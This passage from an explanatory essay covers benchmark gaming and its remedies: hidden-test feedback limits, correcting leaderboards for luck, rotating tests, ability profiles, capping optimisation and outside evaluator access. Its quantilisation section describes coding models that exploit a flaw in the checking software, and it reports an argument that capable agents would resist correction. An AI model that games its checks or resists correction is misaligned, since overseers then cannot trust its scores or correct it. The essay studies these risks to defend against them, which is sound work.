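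The proof assumes that developers know the quality of each other's models, and that a better model always keeps its advantage when both train equally. It also does not cover contamination. Equal training would not fix that, because a model that has memorised the test answers will still have them after everyone else has practised.

### Releasing fewer scores

A hidden test can lose its value because its organiser reports scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half of them will score above 50 per cent by luck, by an average of 0.4 percentage points. If the team keeps those and takes a majority vote on each question, it will score about 57 per cent. With 10,000 submissions, it would score about 71 per cent without knowing anything about the subject.

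Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm that gives the team much less to work with:

1. The organiser scores a new submission on the hidden test and keeps the result private.
2. The organiser compares it with the best score that the team has been shown so far.
3. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the organiser releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
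4. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again.

If the margin is one point and the starting score is 50, only about 2 per cent of the random submissions will get past 51. Once one does, the next must get past 52, which about one in 30,000 would do. The team can no longer tell which of its other submissions were slightly lucky, so it cannot pick those out to combine.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the Ladder's guarantee with a randomised version. With n test questions, the original's error shrinks as 1/n^(1/3) and the new version's as 1/n^0.4. Halving the error takes eight times as many questions with the original and about 5.7 times as many with the new version. The paper also explains why the method has to give so little feedback. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² queries when each query depends on the earlier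 answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best result.

The drawback is that the Ladder misses a real improvement of half a point. A larger obstacle today is that it works only if the organiser alone holds the test. When a benchmark's questions and answers are public, developers can score themselves as often as they like.

Organisers can also correct for luck after models have been scored. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adjusts each leaderboard score for the luck that its rank implies, and groups models into tiers where their order is uncertain. Adding tasks also helps, but it takes about four times as many tasks to halve the amount by which luck is expected to inflate the winner's score. The paper advises developers to claim a record only when their lead is larger than this expected inflation.

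*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a rule for companies that enter many near-copies of one model. The developer has to rank its own versions, and no version can score higher than one the developer ranked above it. Two identical copies on Chatbot Arena once scored 1,052 and 1,069. If their developer had ranked the lower-scoring copy first, both would have received 1,052. Under this rule, entering 27 versions would give no better chance of a lucky score than entering one, provided the developer has to rank them before seeing any votes.

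This rule can put a developer at a disadvantage for ranking its models honestly. If its best model gets an unluckily low score, the rule also lowers the second best, which might otherwise have won a separate leaderboard for open models. The developer may then prefer to misreport the order. A variant of the rule overrides the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to determine the order.

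### Hiding the test and replacing it

A private test stops developers from memorising the answers, and replacing it regularly limits the time they have to tune their models to it. In the school district that changed its achievement test, scores on the test in use had become inflated by about half a school year after four years. If the inflation grew steadily, a new test every year would have kept it to about an eighth of a school year. Replacing the test works only if the new one differs from the old one in ways teachers can't predict.

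Scores on new tests are hard to compare with scores on old ones. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet as faithfully as they could, but models still scored more than ten points lower on the copy. Anyone who compared a new model's 70 per cent on the copy with an old model's 80 per cent on the original would have wrongly concluded that models were getting worse. Researchers can avoid this by running some of the same models on both versions and using the results to convert scores between them, as the line fitted to the ImageNet results does.

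Writing the questions is also getting harder. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models initially scored zero. Designers now have to be cleverer and sometimes misjudge whether models still have room to improve on a test. The speaker considers this acceptable.

Keeping a test secret also has weaknesses. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it. Outsiders can't look for faults in a test they can't see, and faults were common in the public coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited. If the questions were published once retired, outsiders could at least check them then. A private test also doesn't prevent practice on similar tasks, which is the main doubt about the scores on ARC-AGI-3.

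### Many measures, or a profile

Adding measures makes gaming harder, because a developer that neglects something is more likely to lose points for it. But if the measures rank models differently, the overall ranking becomes fragile. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that treats benchmarks as voters in an election and finds that minor changes can alter the result when the voters disagree.

For example, suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third, so its average rank is 1.33 against 1.67 for B. Then two new models enter, coming last on the first two tests but placing between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B still averages 1.67. B now leads although neither model's answers have changed, and a developer who wanted B to win could have entered the two extra models on purpose.

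A profile avoids the problem by keeping the score for each ability separate. The ADeLe Team rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales, which include reasoning, attention and knowledge of several sciences. A language model uses a written rubric to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5. Researchers then plot how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. If a model usually answers mathematics questions correctly up to level 3, it will probably fail one at level 4, however high its average score.

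The same ratings show what a benchmark tests. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed the abilities its designers claimed to measure and those its questions actually measured. The overlap between the two lists was 40 per cent for the best benchmark and zero for nine of the others.

The profiles predict results fairly well. For 15 models, the team used them to estimate the chance of success on individual questions, then checked how often a question the model got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The average was 82 per cent for new questions from familiar tasks and 80 per cent for unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o was the most predictable model, at 88 and 85 per cent. A language model trained to make the same forecasts ranked the questions almost as well, but on unfamiliar tasks its probabilities were off by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared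 with 2.2 for the profiles.

Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scales don't shift when new models appear. But they depend on someone's choice of abilities and, like nomological networks, may use categories that suit people but not machines. The newest models tested were of o1's generation, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger ones have appeared since.

A profile also depends on the model's answers, so if a model has memorised a benchmark, its abilities will look higher on every scale on which the benchmark makes demands. The profile could help expose this, because the model would do worse than predicted on new questions with the same demands. Nobody seems to have tried training a model to improve its profile, so it is unknown how well profiles resist optimisation.

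### Optimising less

A developer can also keep a flawed measure and optimise it less. Maier and colleagues reason that nobody can write down everything a developer wants from a general-purpose system, so nobody can calculate how the proxy's error behaves at the extremes. According to heavy-tail theory, that behaviour determines whether further optimisation helps or harms. Because the error can grow in any direction the proxy leaves out, they expect that enough optimisation will normally cause harm. They propose stopping training early, with a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimise beyond a certain point.

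The reward-model experiments support the idea of a margin. On their curve for best-of-n sampling, a developer who stops at half the best distance from the original model still gets 75 per cent of the maximum gain, while one who goes to three times the best distance ends up with a loss three times as large as that gain. Guessing low is therefore much safer when the best distance is uncertain.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection instead of training. The developer ranks the options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share q, without preferring the very best. No option can then come up more than 1/q times as often as it would in a purely random choice, so a rare disaster stays fairly rare. Take the earlier example of coding models in which one version in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checking software, and suppose that the company has 5,000 versions:

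| How the company chooses | Chance of picking an exploiter | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 99% | About 0 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | About 1.7 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | About 1.2 |
| At random from all versions | 0.1% | 0 |

The guarantee only limits risk relative to the share of exploiters among all versions. If that share were a tenth, choosing from the top 10 per cent would give no protection. Small risks also add up, since a company that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1 per cent risk of being bad, has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one bad choice.

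The argument for a cap depends on nobody being able to locate the breaking point in advance, which also means that nobody can know whether a given cap lies below it. In many cases a developer can do without that knowledge by watching a held-out test and going back to an earlier version when the results get worse. Maier and colleagues would answer that it may be too late to go back. They argue that a capable agent has reason to resist correction whatever its goal is, because it can achieve more if it keeps running unchanged. They cite philosophers who dispute this, including David Thorstad. The case for setting a cap before any sign of trouble depends largely on who is right.

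A cap also prevents real gains when the proxy is good. Training on next-word prediction kept producing broader abilities for years, and an early cap would have stopped that. Competition also discourages caps, because a company that stops early will tend to rank below one that doesn't.

### Access for outside evaluators

Several of these remedies need access that outsiders rarely have. An evaluator must be able to train a commercial model to give it the same practice as its rivals, and must see its training data to check for contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most language models have no public figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests, and that third parties cannot measure the overlap. They want developers to report it.

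When METR worked at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, its access let it include unreleased models in its estimate of the pace of progress and compare a public risk report with the private version. A developer that expects outside evaluators to have such access has less reason to make its public numbers look good.

How much checking it takes to deter a company from inflating its results depends on what the evaluator can publish. Suppose an inflated result is worth G to the company, and public exposure would wipe out that gain and cause a further loss of L. The company gains on average from inflating the result as long as the chance of exposure is below G/(G + L). If L is four times G, the evaluator can deter inflation by exposing more than one inflated result in five. But if the company can keep half of the findings out of the published report, the evaluator has to detect more than two in five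 to have the same effect.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and OpenAI had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. Both pressures would be weaker if the company and the evaluator agreed, before the evaluator had found anything, how long access would last and what the company could remove from the report.
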